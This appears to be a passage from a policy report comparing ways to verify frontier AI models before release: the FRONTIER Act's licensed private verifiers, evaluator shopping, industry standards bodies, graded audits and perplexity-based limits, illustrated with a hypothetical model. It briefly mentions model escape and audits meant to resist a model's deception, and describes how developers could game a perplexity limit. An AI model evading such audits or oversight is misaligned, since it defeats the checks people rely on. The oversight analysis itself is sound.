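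CAISI would also develop some of its measures with the companies and use data they supplied. The companies' involvement matters most for AI that improves itself, because there is no agreed way to measure self-improvement. The Institute argues that whoever defines that test also decides what counts as dangerous. It recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over their content.

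### Licensed private verifiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July with co-sponsors from both parties, including Democrat Lori Trahan. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it to two committees the same day. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it first, though members could reintroduce it.

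The bill would require each of the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to check AI developers. This requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

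The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That is close to the rule an impartial gatekeeper would follow, but the bill does not fix any of the figures, so a developer and a verifier could both apply it correctly and reach opposite results. Suppose they agree that Larch will bring $3 billion of benefits a year and that an attack using it would cost $1 trillion. If the developer puts the yearly chance of an attack at one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion a year and Larch passes. The verifier's estimate might instead be one in 200, which raises the expected loss to $5 billion a year, so Larch fails.

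Developers would still publish their own risk thresholds, and could change them if they published a justification within 30 days. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. These requirements might limit how lax a threshold could be, but the bill does not require them to. Each verifier would submit its own tests and methods to a new under secretary of commerce, who would license only verifiers whose tests and methods were adequate. Two licensed verifiers could therefore measure the same danger differently.

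Fathom, a group that backs the bill, argues that fixed rules would fall behind the science, whereas competing verifiers would keep improving their methods and could lose their licences for poor work. This flexibility addresses the worry that Congress would write a bad test into law.

Competition will favour good verifiers only if someone can tell which ones are good. Suppose a lax verifier clears 20 dangerous models, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that any of them causes a disaster within ten years is only about 18%, so if the government waited for one, the verifier would probably keep its licence. The bill offers a better check, because the under secretary could order a new assessment at any time to test the original findings. These reassessments would work like the repeat readings in Gujarat if officials ordered them often enough, but the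 bill sets no minimum.

The bill would also require developers to respond to verifiers' recommendations, a duty they mostly lack today. Verifiers would report at least every six months. A developer would have 14 days to explain how it would make the recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was enough. The under secretary would receive the results within 30 days of the original report. However, the bill's fines for this process cover failures such as refusing access or not submitting a report. Later regulations would determine when a developer must make the corrections.

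A verifier would have more influence in an emergency. If it decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding.

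Those rules respond to several complaints about the Fable 5 directive. The secretary would have to give reasons for an order and say what would end it, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify it. No federal official could use another law to restrict a model on the same grounds. But the secretary would only have to consult the under secretary and could issue an order over that official's objection, so a political appointee could still overrule technical experts.

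The bill also leaves unclear how bad the evidence would have to be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A broad reading would cover any dangerous model that people can already use, while a narrower one would require signs that an attack or an escape was close. The secretary would choose between these readings, at least until a court ruled.

Sexton's more basic objection is that neither a verifier nor an official would have to decide before a model's public release whether to block it. Suppose the verifier reports on Larch's developer in March, and the developer launches Larch in June. The next regular report might not come until September. If the verifier concluded sooner that Larch had made the March findings out of date, it would have seven days to say so, but nobody would have to reach a conclusion before the launch. The developer could therefore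 start selling Larch in June even if the evidence was still unclear.

Congress could fix this by requiring a signed verdict from the verifier before each major launch. Launches would then depend on the verifier, so its mistakes would matter more and a slow review could delay a safe model.

The bill might not cover some dangerous models, because it applies only to those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in Anthropic's plan. The under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better training methods eventually let a developer build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. Under Anthropic's plan, an agency would review the criteria every year, and a capability threshold might eventually replace the compute figure.

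The new system would also take time to build. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the under secretary who would have to write most of the rules. Those rules would be due 180 days after the bill became law, and the first developers could have a further year after the first licence to hire a verifier. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the earliest hiring deadline would probably fall in mid-2028.

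The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill would displace. The Institute warned that OpenAI's plan could leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of working federal rules, and the FRONTIER Act carries a similar risk. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping state laws in force until the first verifiers are working.

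### Who should choose the verifier, and who should pay?

Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, so Sexton warns that badly designed rules could turn verifiers into "rubber stamps". The bill bars developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result of the separate yearly compliance audit, but it leaves the details of the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the Commerce Department. Even a verifier paid a flat fee would have reason to be lenient if it wanted the developer to hire it again.

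Anthropic calls a company's search for the most lenient evaluator "evaluator shopping". Its framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on qualities such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high.

Suppose six firms could assess Larch, which scores 79%. The firms would fail it for scoring 70%, 72%, 75%, 78%, 80% and 84% or higher, respectively. If the developer could choose the firm, it would pick one of the two most lenient, and Larch would pass. Random assignment among all six would give Larch a two in three chance of failing. If the agency's ratings also excluded the two most lenient firms, Larch would certainly fail.

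However, random assignment would not make the threshold consistent. If Larch scored 76%, three of the four remaining firms would fail it and one would pass it. Two developers with equally dangerous models could get different verdicts by luck. To prevent that, all the firms would have to apply the same published threshold, which neither Anthropic's framework nor the FRONTIER Act provides.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay for verification but not choose the verifier. Taxpayers would not bear the cost, and a verifier could not win more work by pleasing the company it checks. Anthropic's framework suggests pooled or government funding, and perhaps a waiting period before evaluators take jobs with developers. But companies that jointly controlled a common fund could cut off money to an evaluator that criticized them, so a compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions.

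The Institute asks whether private verifiers are necessary. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do themselves, but the United States has only about five frontier developers. Government testers would not depend on a developer's fees, and they could use classified information more easily. Anthropic also thinks a government agency could eventually take over the evaluator's work.

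Government testing could leave the executive branch in control of both the test and the veto. Sexton warns of White House interference and thinks private verifiers might help insulate decisions from politics. ARI would combine government and private roles. Accredited private firms would check developers under government supervision, carry out examinations that officials request, and use what they learn to help revise the standards. Only the government could go to court to stop a model.

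### An industry standards body, or graded audits

The members of an industry body like the one Hassabis suggested would know which tests had become too easy and could replace them without waiting for a legislature. A common threshold would also stop one developer from winning customers by adopting a laxer one.

Its independence would depend on how members voted. Suppose five developers would choose thresholds of 65%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% for Larch's test, and none wants a threshold stricter than its own. If all five had to agree, they would set it at 85%, the laxest. A majority vote would probably produce 75%. Under either rule, the people deciding how much risk the public should bear would work for companies that profit from releases.

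The same members could also change the threshold when several of them had models close to it. If the evidence about a model was unclear, its developer would decide how to interpret it unless the body had judges of its own. A government could reduce these problems by approving the body's rules and making membership compulsory. American stockbrokers work under a private regulator, FINRA, that the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. That kind of backing would let an industry body fine or exclude a company that broke the rules, whereas a developer that disliked the threshold could leave a voluntary body.

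*Frontier AI Auditing* would leave the release decision with the developer and make outside checks more informative. It proposes four levels of assurance, from short audits to continuous verification that could withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. Customers and insurers could then tell whether a clean report followed a short audit or months of deep access. Developers and auditors could start using these levels without a new law.

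But these levels describe only how much confidence to place in an audit. Even if the most thorough audit confirmed that Larch scores 79%, the developer could release it. If the auditor could not tell whether the score was 71% or 79%, the auditor would report that uncertainty, and the developer would decide how to respond. Graded audits would therefore work better alongside a threshold set by someone other than the developer.

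### Could one number work for every developer?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested shared limits based on perplexity that could apply to every company, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up.

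A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If it always gives the correct token a 25% chance, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If it gives the correct token a 50% chance, its perplexity is 2. When the chances vary, researchers average them using logarithms:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. The average inside the brackets is called the loss, or log-perplexity. Researchers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

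An evaluator who measures perplexity does not have to write hard questions or find the best way to draw out a model's abilities. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a compute threshold misses. A member of METR's staff makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), though he doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Pachocki accepted a commercial disadvantage by publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures, since they show rivals how far the company has got.

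In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, outside researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) quickly analysed the results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. If thresholds were set 0.05 apart, companies would take more than two years to move from one to the next at the old rate, but less than four months at the new one. Whoever set the thresholds would have to decide whether to space them by capability or by the time that safety work needs.

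Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures. He called the measure an excellent research tool but warned that using it as the basis for a limit has drawbacks that a complete system for pacing AI would need to address. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit on perplexity would therefore miss the abilities a model gains at that stage.

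Evidence from open models, which anyone can download, suggests that this gap is large. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares models from different dates that have the same perplexity, using an index that combines many capability tests. Their scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A fixed limit on perplexity might therefore slow progress by half at most. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models, especially if a limit made companies put all their effort into other methods.

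A developer could also game the limit by keeping its model's perplexity artificially high. If perplexity were measured on computer code, a developer could leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. The finished model would be more capable than expected from its perplexity. An outside evaluator could make this harder by choosing the text and keeping it secret, but it would need access to the model before the later training.

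Companies would also have to agree on units, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give every correct character a 50% chance. They predict text equally well, but a model with four-character tokens would have a perplexity of 16 per token, while one with five-character tokens would have a perplexity of 32. Measuring perplexity per character would solve this.

A limit on perplexity would mainly control how fast general ability grows. Perplexity doesn't measure whether Larch helps novices make a biological weapon, so someone would still need to set a separate threshold for that.

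The proposal handles uncertainty more cautiously than the other designs. As Kaplan describes it, companies would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. If the evidence was unclear, the developer would have to wait. But Pachocki suggests that each company could adopt the limits for itself, and unless an outsider judged the milestone, a company that wanted to continue would also decide whether it was ready.
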